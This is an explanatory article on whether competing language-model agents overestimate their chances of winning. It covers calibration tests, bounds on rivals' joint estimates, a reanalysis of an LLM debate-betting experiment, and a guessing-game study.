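# Do competing language model agents overestimate their own chances of success?

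## How to tell whether competing agents overestimate their chances

A language model agent is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes actions over several steps instead of answering a single question. Researchers and companies now run these agents against one another in debates, auctions, bargaining, competition for paid work, and games of strategy and war. In all of these settings, choosing well depends partly on estimating one's own chances of success. An agent that overestimates its chances may overpay, refuse a settlement it should have taken, or start a fight it will lose. Psychologists have studied the same error in people since the 1970s, and most of the tools for detecting it come from psychology and economics.

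Suppose two agents are about to debate, and each privately gives itself a 75% chance of winning. Exactly one will win, so it seems wrong that their estimates sum to 150%. One such pair doesn't show that agents overestimate their chances, but a long run of such pairs is strong evidence that they do.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" can refer to at least three errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance or chance of success, as when a student who got three answers right believes she got five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student believes she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain of a belief, even an unflattering one. If a hundred students are each 90% sure they scored below five, but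 twenty scored five or more, they are overprecise about a bad result.

These distinctions are harder to draw in a contest. "I have a 75% chance of beating this rival" is both an estimate of success and a ranking. Moore and Healy also point out that when researchers ask for confidence one question at a time, they cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right is both. The same problem arises with a single win probability per contest. For competing agents, then, overestimation means expecting to succeed more often than they do, whatever combination of these errors causes it.

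People can also overestimate their own scores while placing themselves too low relative to others, or the reverse. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes they averaged 8.86 and guessed 8.64. On hard quizzes they averaged 0.71 and guessed 1.50. This tendency to overestimate oneself on hard tasks and underestimate oneself on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. Relative to other participants, however, the students placed themselves 1.36 points too low on hard quizzes and 0.48 points too high on easy ones. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. When the students were about 90% confident that their score fell within a given range, it did so 73% of the time.

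Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't depend on vanity. A student expects some score m before a quiz, say 5 out of 10, and leaves with a rough impression y of her score. A reasonable estimate is αm + (1 − α)y, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the impression gets vaguer. If α = 0.2 and impressions are right on average, students who scored 1 will guess 1.8 on average, and students who scored 9 will guess 8.2. A student knows even less about how other people did, so she relies more on her starting expectation when estimating their scores. If she and a rival both scored 1, she might guess 1.8 for herself and 3 for the rival, overestimating her own score while believing she did worse than the rival.

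Rivals can also both underestimate their chances. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. If both contestants estimate this way, their chances sum to 12% when they should sum to 100%, which shows that their estimates are wrong on average, just as a sum of 150% would.

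Language models show the hard-easy effect too, at least on questions with known answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, the newest of them from 2025, and found 88% average confidence against 79% accuracy. Nearly all the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2%, but they were right only 9.6% of the time. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found the same direction of error in three older models, though their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. It also computed an overplacement score by having each model answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Stated confidence changed with the role while accuracy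 stayed about the same, so the result reflects role-playing and is weak evidence of how a model rates itself against an actual rival.

In a two-sided contest with exactly one winner, the average contestant wins half the time however obscure the subject, whereas average quiz scores vary with difficulty. A model that is usually right four times in five, and expects the same success rate in a contest, could overestimate its chances in every evenly matched contest for the reason Moore and Healy give. The error would be just as large even if this explained it.

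### Scoring one agent's forecasts

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it wins. For example, it should win 70% of the contests in which it gives itself a 70% chance. The crudest check is to subtract the agent's win rate from its average stated chance of winning. A positive difference means the agent overestimated its chances on average. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every success got a higher probability than every failure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability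 and the outcome, with a win coded as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better.

The table gives invented forecasts from four agents, each of which plays eight contests and wins four.

| Agent | Odds given before its four wins | Odds given before its four losses | Average | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Informed | 75, 75, 75, 25 | 75, 25, 25, 25 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
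| Boastful sorter | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Boaster | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing which contests to enter. The boastful sorter overestimates its chances by 30 points, yet anyone who knew its habits could use its estimates to pick out every win in advance. The two have identical Brier scores, so a Brier score alone cannot show that an agent overestimates. A poor AUROC cannot show it either. The only way to tell is to compare the agent's average odds with its results.

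The Brier score gives an agent a reason to report its chances honestly. If an agent believes its chance is p and states s, its expected penalty is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest when s = p. Moore and Healy paid their students by a similar quadratic rule, so shading an estimate up or down lowered a student's pay on average.

It also matters when agents are asked for their estimates, because an agent that starts out underconfident and ends up overconfident can look well calibrated on average over the whole run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found late-stage overconfidence that disappeared when they pooled all the stages. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. These agents had no rivals, but in a competition too, an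 estimate made before the first move and one made just before the verdict are different measurements.

### What two rivals' estimates must add up to

The tests so far compare one agent's estimates with its own record. When two agents are in the same contest, we can also test their estimates for joint coherence, meaning whether both can be right.

Two calibrated debaters can give estimates of their own chances that sum to more than 100% in a single contest, because they may know different things. Suppose debater A knows nothing useful and always says 50%, while debater B has seen the verdicts in advance and says 100% or 0%. Both are calibrated, but their estimates sum to 150% whenever B wins and 50% whenever A wins.

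Private information cannot shift the average of calibrated estimates, though. If A and B are both calibrated, each agent's average stated chance of winning equals the share of contests it wins. Exactly one of them wins each contest, so their two averages sum to 100%, and the estimates from both sides together average 50% over many contests. A strong agent may average 80% if its weaker rival averages 20%. In self-play, where copies of one model face each other and neither has an advantage, each copy should average 50%.

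This follows from an old principle in probability theory, which *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) calls the martingale condition. An agent's updated belief, averaged over everything it might learn, must equal its starting belief. The paper also gives a version in terms of trade. Suppose a bookmaker sells each of two competing agents a ticket worth one dollar if that agent wins, priced at the agent's own stated odds. Each agent thinks the price is fair. The bookmaker pays out exactly one dollar per contest, so if the two estimates sum to more than 100% on average, the bookmaker makes a steady profit. Arieli and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents who share a starting belief, a pattern of beliefs is possible exactly when no trading scheme of this general sort can make money.

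The averaging test does not require knowing who won, which helps a great deal where the judges are unreliable. A failure shows that at least one side overestimates its chances, but not which. A pass does not show that either agent judges its chances accurately, because one agent's overestimates can cancel its rival's underestimates, and an agent that says 90% and 10% at random also averages 50%. If draws are possible, the two averages should sum to less than 100%. An agent can also fail without reasoning badly from evidence, if it starts with a false belief that it is generally better than its rivals and then updates correctly on each contest.

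Private information also stops justifying conflicting estimates as the sides come to know the same things. Under Robert Aumann's 1976 Agreement Theorem, two rational agents who start from the same beliefs cannot hold different estimates of the same event once those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Arieli and colleagues prove that when estimates are nearly common knowledge, they must be nearly equal. Two such agents who have read the same transcript and openly exchanged odds therefore cannot both keep putting their own chance of winning at 75%.

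### The one-third limit

Averages omit detail, and sometimes a researcher has only a count of the contests in which both sides were confident. That count has an upper limit. Let a be the share of contests in which A claims at least a 75% chance of success, and b the share in which B does.

If A and B are both calibrated, each wins at least three quarters of the contests in which it is confident. If A is confident in a share a of all contests and B in a share b, then A wins at least 0.75a of all contests and B wins at least 0.75b. No contest has two winners, so 0.75a + 0.75b cannot exceed 1, and a + b is at most 4/3.

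If both agents are calibrated, A's confident losses make up at most 0.25a of all contests and B's at most 0.25b, for a total of at most 0.25(a + b). When both sides are confident, one of them must lose, so each such contest produces one confident loss. The share of contests in which both are confident is therefore also at most 0.25(a + b). Since a + b is at most 4/3, that share is at most one third.

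The loss-counting argument above is a special case of an inequality in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019), which limits how often two well-informed experts can disagree sharply about the same event. Both the inequality and the argument work for any threshold t above one half, and both sides can claim a chance of at least t in at most (1 − t)/t of contests. The limit is one contest in nine at 90%, two in three at 60%, and nearly all contests just above 50%. So when the two sides hold different information, a report that both usually thought themselves favourites is very weak evidence of overestimation, but the evidence gets stronger quickly as the claimed chances rise.

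An example shows that calibrated agents can reach one third. Before each debate, a dealer spoils A's notes, spoils B's notes, or leaves both alone, with equal probability. A debater with spoiled notes always loses, two debaters with good notes are evenly matched, and each sees only its own notes. If a debater's notes are good, there is a 50% chance that its rival's are spoiled and it will certainly win, and a 50% chance that both have good notes and it is equally likely to win or lose. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 75%. In the third of debates where the dealer spoils nothing, both debaters say 75%, which is the correct estimate given what each can see.

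*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports that both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of debates between language models. That is nearly twice the limit for well-calibrated debaters. The paper calls such paired claims "mathematically impossible", but well-calibrated debaters could both make them in a single debate, just not at that rate in the long run.

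Looking only at contests that took place can make calibrated agents seem overconfident. If debaters with spoiled notes withdraw in the dealer example, both sides have good notes in every remaining debate. Both therefore said 75% beforehand, but each side wins only half the time. These debates show overestimation even though the estimates were calibrated over all the scheduled debates. The test is fair only if it includes every contest for which the agents gave odds, or if the agents gave their odds knowing that the rival had chosen to compete. An agent that knows this and still says 75% has ignored the evidence that its rival also has good notes, a mistake closely related to the winner's curse in auctions.

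### Many agents and few places

If N agents compete for K places, their calibrated chances of getting a place must sum to K on average, so the average claim is K/N. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) prove this in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* They also prove a limit on confident claims. If a share x of entrants each make a calibrated claim of at least a chance q of a place, and there are places for a share y of entrants, then qx cannot exceed y. With two agents, one place and q = 0.75, at most two thirds of calibrated claims can be that high, which is equivalent to the 4/3 in the previous argument.

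Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in an earlier version under the same title, illustrate the companion result with ten people about to sit a mathematics test that has three top places. If seven of them each claim at least an even chance of a top place, their chances add up to at least three and a half places, which is impossible with only three available. Six of them can make that claim without error, for example if a brief conversation has revealed that six have advanced degrees in mathematics and four stopped at high school, and the six have no idea how they compare with one another.

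These results came out of a criticism of the famous finding that most people rate themselves better than average at things like driving. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that such data alone cannot show overconfidence. In their standard example, there are equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given year are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows their own type at first. After a year, three fifths of drivers have had no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of these has a 5/9 chance of being a good driver. So 60% of drivers correctly conclude that they are probably in the top third. Perfect reasoning therefore allows most people to think themselves above average, but it doesn't allow a group's average claimed chance of getting a place to exceed the share of places available.

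Benoît and colleagues tried their tests on 74 students, asking each for their chance of finishing in the top half on a quiz. The answers averaged 67.2%, against a correct 50% (or nearly 52%, allowing for rounding in the method). Yet the same answers passed all nineteen tests that only counted confident claims. In one, 35% of the students claimed at least an 80% chance, when as many as 62% could rationally have done so. Counting confident claims can miss overestimation that the average reveals, so the average is the better test when the full set of odds is available.

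Comparing people's choices with their actual results makes the tests stricter. In another of their experiments, 52% of the participants preferred a bet on finishing in the top 30% to an even chance of the same prize. That is within the permitted 60%. But if those who chose the bet had judged their chances accurately, at least half of them should have finished in the top 30%, and only about a third did.

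### Stated odds, implied odds and mere behaviour

Everything so far requires the agents' own estimates of their chances. Often nobody asked the agents for these estimates, and studies of competing agents use quite different substitutes.

Stated odds, the probability an agent gives when asked, are the most direct evidence. They provide a number for each contest, so researchers can test both calibration and joint coherence. However, an agent may state one probability and act on another. Experiments with people usually address this by paying them for accuracy, but the incentive is not always strong. In the experiment that produced the 67.2% average, a student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points gave up less than 54 cents in expected winnings.

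Implied odds are the probability of success that would make a bid, an entry or an attack sensible. If entering a contest costs 30 dollars and winning pays 40, entry makes sense for an agent that cares only about expected money if its chance of winning is at least 75%. Such choices usually give only a bound on an agent's confidence. In one experiment by Benoît and colleagues, 74% of participants chose a ten-dollar bet on finishing in the top half over a 50% chance of ten dollars from a bag of poker chips. When the bag offered a 60% chance, 22% of those people switched to it, so their confidence had apparently been between 50% and 60%. The inference can also mislead when an agent cares about more than money. Benoît and colleagues note that people like to have control over their situation, and may bet on themselves at odds they know to be poor. An agent might also bid high because it was instructed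 to be aggressive.

We cannot infer a probability from mere behaviour, meaning an action whose payoffs are unknown or that many different beliefs would justify. In a well-known experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, participants decided whether to enter a market in which only the top-ranked entrants would do better than by staying out. More of them entered when the ranking depended on a test of skill than when it was random, and Camerer and Lovallo interpreted the difference as overconfidence. Benoît and colleagues replied that the extra entry did not show overconfidence, because overconfident entrants would lose money on average and these entrants had positive expected profits. Similarly, an agent that attacks in a simulated crisis may expect to win, or it may expect to lose but rate surrender as worse.

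## Debates in which both sides expect to win

A formal debate suits the averaging test because exactly one side wins and both sides can give their odds before the verdict. In May 2025, Prasad and Nguyen had language models debate one another and repeatedly bet on themselves. Their experiment provides the most direct evidence that competing agents overestimate their chances.

### The experiment

Ten models debated six policy motions. In each debate, one model argued for the motion (the proposition) and another argued against it (the opposition) over three rounds of speeches. Both sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. After each round, each debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, and Prasad and Nguyen read the bet as a percentage chance of winning. A jury of language models then picked the winner of each debate.

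Prasad and Nguyen chose a zero-sum contest so that misjudging the difficulty of a motion could not excuse high bets on both sides.

Each of the four conditions had 60 debates. Different models debated each other in the first condition, and each model debated a copy of itself in the other three. In one of these self-play conditions, the bets were private and the debaters were given no odds. In another, both copies were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the third, the bets were public. The table gives the average bets after the first and last rounds, the average sum of the two sides' closing bets, and how often both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning.

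| Condition | Opening average | Closing average | Both sides' closing bets added together | Debates in which both claimed 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 167% | 61.7% (37 of 60) |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 150% | 35.0% (21 of 60) |
| Copies told the odds were even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 114% | 0% |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 148% | 33.3% (20 of 60) |

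### Could both sides have been right?

Both debaters could claim at least a 75% chance of winning without contradiction, because they had different information. Prasad and Nguyen call this "a logical impossibility", which would be true if the debaters had the same information. At the first bet, each debater had read its own opening speech and nothing by its rival. At the last bet, each had read all three of its own speeches but only two of its rival's. A debater that has just written an unusually good speech has reason to raise its odds, and sometimes both debaters will have written one.

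If debaters are calibrated, differing information can explain these paired claims in at most one third of debates, or 20 in 60. Debates between different models produced 37, far above that limit. If the true rate were one third, the count in 60 independent debates would have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so 37 is more than four standard deviations too high. The debates share ten models and six motions, so they aren't fully independent, but the excess is large. Debates between copies produced 21 with private bets, which is one over the limit and could easily be chance, and 20 with public bets, which is exactly at the limit. Copies that knew the odds were even never both claimed 75%.

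Calibrated debaters reach the one-third limit only in contrived cases, though, like that of the spoiled notes. In a more natural case, the better of two speeches always wins, and each debater knows how its own speech ranks among all the speeches that debaters might give, but knows nothing about its rival's. A debater whose speech is better than 75% of the others correctly gives itself a 75% chance of winning. Each debater has a speech at least that good a quarter of the time, so both do in one debate in sixteen, or about four in 60. The self-play counts of 21 and 20 don't break the general limit, but they look much too high for copies whose only private information was their latest speech and their own thoughts about it.

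The averages are clearer evidence, because private information can't explain an average above 50%. Seven of the eight averages in the table are above 50%, including every closing average. The exception is the opening average of the copies that had just learned that their chance was 50%. At the closing estimates, the bookmaker from the earlier example would take in about $1.67 per debate between different models and pay out $1. Even the copies that knew their chance was 50% would pay $1.14 between them.

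That last excess is the smallest, but it is probably not noise. The closing average of 57.1% comes from 120 bets. Even if individual bets had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 120 independent bets would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, which puts 57.1% almost four standard errors above 50%. This condition therefore fails the averaging test, although it passes the one-third test with no confident pairs.

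Making bets public lowered debaters' final confidence by only about one point. Average public bets rose from 63.5% to 74.2% over the debate, while private ones rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Seeing the other side's bets should have helped more, because a copy that sees its rival betting heavily on itself learns that a debater with the same abilities has looked at much the same debate and reached the opposite conclusion. Under the agreement theorem, two rational debaters with the same starting beliefs could not openly maintain such estimates. Some disagreement was still reasonable here, because each side had just written a speech that the other hadn't read. Public bets also gave debaters a motive to bluff by betting high to look strong, but the averages show no sign that they did.

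### Why the rise is worse than the starting level

The opening bets may be excusable if each model reasoned correctly from a false belief that it was better than its opponent. Experience could correct that belief.

This can't be the full explanation, because the bets rise. Suppose a debater puts its chance of winning at p when it is really a lower value, q, and then interprets every speech correctly. Its closing estimate averages w in the debates it wins and l in those it loses. The debater expects its closing estimates to average pw + (1 − p)l, which must equal p by the martingale condition. They will actually average qw + (1 − q)l, which is lower than p by (p − q)(w − l). Since w is at least as large as l when the debater reads the evidence correctly, a debater that starts out too confident should on average become less so.

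With the figures for different models, the average opening confidence p is 72.9% and the win rate q is 50%. If the speeches are moderately informative, so that eventual winners close at 80%, the martingale condition puts eventual losers at about 54%. The overall closing average would then be about 67%, six points below the opening average. The real debaters' average rose by more than ten points, to 83.3%, so they were misreading the debate itself, and their error grew as they saw more of it.

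One plausible cause is that debaters give their own case too much weight. *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?* (Windschitl, Rose and colleagues, 2008) describes this habit in people, who often judge their chances in a competition mostly by their own strengths and neglect their rival's. Most competitors then become too optimistic when the task is easy for everyone and too pessimistic when it is hard for everyone. Windschitl and colleagues also suggest that the habit may have a rational basis, since people usually know more about themselves than about their rivals.

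Language models produce fluent policy speeches easily, so this account predicts what happened. After each round, a debater has seen one more strong speech of its own but not the speech its rival wrote at the same moment. A careful debater would assume that the rival's unseen speech is probably about as good. The account also predicts that on motions so obscure that the models could hardly argue them, both sides would give themselves less than an even chance, like the students who expected to lose a quiz on Amazonian vegetation. Simple boastfulness wouldn't produce that result, but the six motions debated were ordinary policy motions, so they can't test this prediction.

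Copies of the same model that were told the odds were even opened with bets of 50.0%, which only required repeating the number in their instructions. Their bets then drifted upward as the debate went on. A debater may reasonably move off 50% after seeing some of the debate, but the upward and downward moves should cancel out across the two sides.

### Juries and sides

The verdicts are much less trustworthy than the bets. The opposition won 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%), which is surprisingly lopsided if the motions were balanced and the models took both sides.

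Language models are erratic judges of debates, and the order in which they read the arguments can decide the result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested three open models as judges. Given the same instructions before and after the debate, the models first answered 77% to 82% of the questions correctly. After the debate, their accuracy rose to between 86.5% and 94.8% when the arguments were in their original order, but fell to 58.6%, 53.5% and 29.3% when the order was reversed. A Gemma model had both the highest accuracy in the original order (94.8%) and the lowest in the reversed order (29.3%).

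These judges favoured whichever argument came first, while an earlier study of debates with alternating speeches had found a preference for the second speaker, so it is hard to tell what a particular jury's bias would have been. A preference for first or last place could have helped the opposition, depending on how the jurors read the speeches. The six motions may also have been easier to attack than to defend. Having each jury judge every debate twice, once with each side first, would help separate these explanations.

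None of this justifies the debaters' estimates. Had they known about the opposition's advantage, opposition debaters should have averaged about 72% and proposition debaters about 28%, for an overall average of 50%, which is also what both sides should have averaged if they hadn't known. An unreliable jury is a reason for lower confidence. If a jury picks the better side only 80% of the time, even a debater that is certain it argued better should claim no more than an 80% chance of winning. The average closing bet in debates between different models was higher than that.

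Which debaters overestimated their chances does depend on the verdicts. If both sides' opening estimates were near the overall average of 72.9%, the opposition's estimate happened to match its win rate almost exactly, while the proposition overestimated its chances by about 45 points. This doesn't show that arguing against a motion makes a model a good judge of its chances. Comparisons between individual models are even weaker, because each of the ten models took part in only 12 of the 60 debates on average, and a win rate from 12 debates has a standard error of about 14 points even with a perfect jury.

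### Bets in dollars

The wording of the question is a more serious problem because it affects the bets themselves. The prompt framed the answer as a bet of 0 to 100 dollars, but the size of a bet doesn't generally equal the bettor's estimated probability of winning. Suppose a debater has 100 dollars and can bet any part of it at even money. If it cares only about expected winnings, it should bet all 100 dollars at a 51% chance of winning and nothing at 49%. If it follows the Kelly rule, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, it should bet a fraction 2p − 1 of its money, where p is its chance of winning. A 75-dollar bet then implies a chance of 87.5%, and a 50-dollar bet implies 75%.

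Both of these readings make the debaters look worse. At even money, a bettor of either type has reason to stake anything only if it thinks it is the favourite, so if both sides bet, both expect to win. Under the Kelly rule, the copies told that they had an even chance of winning should have staked nothing, but their opening bets averaged exactly 50. This suggests the models treated the bet as a percentage chance of winning, as Prasad and Nguyen did.

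What remains is the possibility that talk of betting makes a model bolder than a plain question would. There is good reason to take this seriously. In an experiment with a prediction market, where traders buy and sell bets on future events, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models often bet against the confidence they had stated separately. A model's bets and its stated probabilities can therefore differ. The debate bets are a mixture of the two, since they have the form of a stake but no money or payoff attached, and nothing happened to a debater that bet too high. (Some debaters' private reasoning also didn't match their bets, which raises a wider question about what any such number means.)

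But the betting language can't easily explain the whole pattern. Every condition used bets, yet the opening averages ranged from 50.0% to 72.9%, so the debaters were responding to what they knew about the contest. If the betting language only made debaters overstate their confidence by a fixed amount, it would raise the first and last bets equally, which wouldn't explain why bets rose during the debate.

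### How human debaters compare

People who debate competitively are overconfident too. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) compared American university debaters' predictions of their own success with their results. Prasad and Nguyen report that the debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. This is about eight points below the opening bets of models facing different models and about the same as those of models facing copies of themselves.

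The larger difference is in the spread. The human predictions had a standard deviation of 35.1 points, far more than the models' bets, which clustered around a fairly high number. Since the human predictions averaged 65%, a spread that wide is possible only if many debaters gave themselves well under a 50% chance. People apparently considered the particular opponent or round and sometimes concluded that they would lose.

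A narrow spread of estimates can be reasonable when debaters know little about their opponents. A university debater may know an opponent's reputation, but a model making its first bet has seen nothing from its rival. If the two are evenly matched, the model's best estimate is close to 50% every time, but the models' estimates clustered above that. A wide spread isn't necessarily good either, since an agent can produce one by guessing at random.

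Meer and Van Wesep found evidence that the human estimates were informative. More experienced debaters remained overconfident, but their predictions became more accurate. The economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite had predicted this combination in a theory in which some overconfidence can persist because confidence improves performance. In their account, a debater who feels sure of winning speaks better, so losing the bias altogether would hurt performance, but getting better at telling strong rounds from weak ones would not.

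It isn't clear that the theory carries over to language models. A model makes its private bet after the speech, and it can write a forceful speech on instruction whatever odds it then gives. A model arguing one side may still come to rate that side more highly, and there is a useful human benchmark for this effect.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. Just before and just after the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that the proposition would win a majority of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Excluding their own debate meant that the estimates measured confidence in the assigned side, not in their own skill. The debaters were paid under a quadratic rule that rewards honest estimates,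 with prizes of up to 50 euros.

Because sides were assigned at random, the proposition and opposition debaters should have given the same answer on average. Instead, the proposition debaters' answers were about 6 points higher before the debate and about 8 points higher after an hour of hearing each other's arguments. The debaters had paid attention to their opponents, since they listed more arguments for the other side after the debate than before it. Raising the prize tenfold did not significantly shrink the gap, and the gap was just as large among more successful debaters.

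So an exchange of arguments didn't bring either people or models closer together. But human debaters' answers, converted into probabilities for their own side, add up to only about 106% across the two sides before the debate and 108% after it, compared with 128% and 150% for copies of the same model with private bets. The human question was about other people's debates, so the measurements aren't the same, but self-persuasion of human strength would explain only a small part of the models' excess over 100%. The rest would have to come from the models' views of their own performance, or from a general habit of giving high numbers, which training may encourage.

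### Asking why the opponent might win

Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of human debaters' overconfidence to how they prepare. Debaters put most of their effort into arguments for their own side, and then don't correct for this when they judge which side is stronger. If something similar happens to models, making them think about the other side's case should reduce their overconfidence.

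Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves might. Confidence then rose by only about 3 points over the debate, compared with more than 10 in the original debates between different models. Describing the opponent as highly skilled had a smaller effect, with confidence still rising by 6.7 points.

The preparation account predicts this difference between the two remedies. Describing the opponent changes how confident a debater should be at the start, but does little to change how it reads each new speech. Asking for the opponent's best case while the debater weighs the speeches leads it to consider some of what it would otherwise leave out.

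Alternatively, the models may have taken a question about losing as a hint that the experimenter wanted a lower number. A model that took the hint would bet less without understanding the debate any better. A measure such as AUROC could test whether the new bets were better at separating the debates a model won from those it lost, but the result would be hard to interpret with juries this unreliable. A corrected average can mean little on its own. For example, telling copies that their chance was 50% made their average opening bet perfect without giving them any information about which debates they would win.

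Reducing the rise in confidence during a debate also doesn't lower the confidence debaters start with. If they open at 70% and close at 73%, their confidence is much more stable than before, but they still overestimate their chances by over 20 points at the close.

Later work on agents without rivals found a similar partial benefit. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated how likely they were to have succeeded at a task they had just finished, and one Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate when the real rate was 22%. Prompts that told the agents to look for faults reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it.

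### Newer models

All ten models in the experiment were available by 9 June 2025, when Prasad and Nguyen posted the third version of their paper, and stronger models have since replaced them. Later papers on debate between language models, up to October 2026, cite the experiment or study related kinds of confidence, but none appears to have rerun it with 2026 models or asked debaters again for their odds of winning.

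Some evidence from solo tasks suggests that newer models still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked several of them for their chance of completing a computer task before they started, and all of them overestimated it. On the easier of two sets of tasks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough. This makes it more likely that current models would also bet too high in a debate. However, a solo task has no opponent and no fixed 50% average success rate, so these gaps are a poor guide to the size of the error in a debate.

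Most later debate studies measure how sure an agent is of its answer, not how likely it thinks it is to win. Two debaters can both be 90% sure of the same answer and both be right, so their confidence levels don't have to add up to 100%. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and neither ever reported less than 60% confidence, but the prompt had told them to be confident. A model persuaded to change its answer often became more confident in the new answer than it had been in its original one. By contrast, a debater predicting whether it will win should become less confident after conceding that its rival is right.

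One of these studies, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), bears on whether debate teaches agents anything about their own reliability. It followed agents through two rounds of cooperative debate, in which they tried to reach a correct answer together. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. AUROC improved slightly, from 0.535 to 0.606. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

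## Guessing games, poker and hidden-piece chess

Debate experiments ask agents directly for their odds of winning, but most research on agents in games doesn't. It usually examines other beliefs, such as how clever an agent thinks its rivals are or where it thinks they have hidden a piece. The evidence from games is more exact, though, because a computer can often work out what a player should have believed.

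### Guessing two thirds of the average

In this game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and one more step of reasoning gives 15. Players who all expect one another to continue this reasoning without end will guess 0, the game's equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its guess alone. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player expects cleverer opponents. In a large group, a guess is the best choice when the average is 1.5 times that guess.

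Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on this game. The prompts described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and each model guessed 50 times under each description. There were no real opponents and no prize. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, with typical medians of 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim calls these 21 models self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

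That ranking would be overplacement if it were false, but the evidence that the models put themselves above other AIs is weak. Kim counts 13 of the 21 models as having the same median guess for "other AI models" as for "AI models like you", though the individual results show 12. All 12 had both medians at 0, the lowest possible guess, so their medians couldn't show a drop against models like themselves. Average guesses did drop for 20 of the 21 models. GPT-4.1's, for example, fell from 5.10 to 0.86 because it chose 0 more consistently. But the effect is small. The medians differ by 1.15 points on average between the two kinds of AI, compared with 15.64 points between humans and other AIs.

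Even the small difference may be justified, because "other AI models" could include old and weak ones. Against other AIs, the seven models that Kim does not count as self-aware guessed about 20 on average, while the 21 that Kim does count guessed about 5. One of those 21 would therefore be right to expect its own kind to guess lower than AI models in general, at least for the models in this study.

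The evidence also supports the ranking of AIs above humans. A guess of 20 makes sense if people average 30, and Kim reports that the most common human guesses are around 22 to 33. But the same ranking would have been wrong a few years earlier. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both of which guessed 50 and would have lost to any lower guess.

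Reading the guesses as a model's ranking of itself is also a problem, because both AI conditions describe the opponents. To find overplacement, we should compare a model's own guess with the guess it expects from its equals. A model that guesses 0 apparently expects everyone else to guess 0 too, which would produce a tie, so its guess implies no advantage. Eight of the 21 models had medians above 0 against "AI models like you", which does imply an advantage. Claude 3 Opus had a median of 11, which is the best guess only if models like it average about 16.5, but they would presumably also guess about 11. This is mild overplacement, and people show it too, since anyone who stops after a few steps of reasoning is assuming that the others stopped sooner.

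The models that guessed 0 made the opposite mistake by overestimating their rivals. If all 28 models had played one another using their average guesses against "other AI models", the overall average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a median guess of 5, would have beaten every model that guessed 0.
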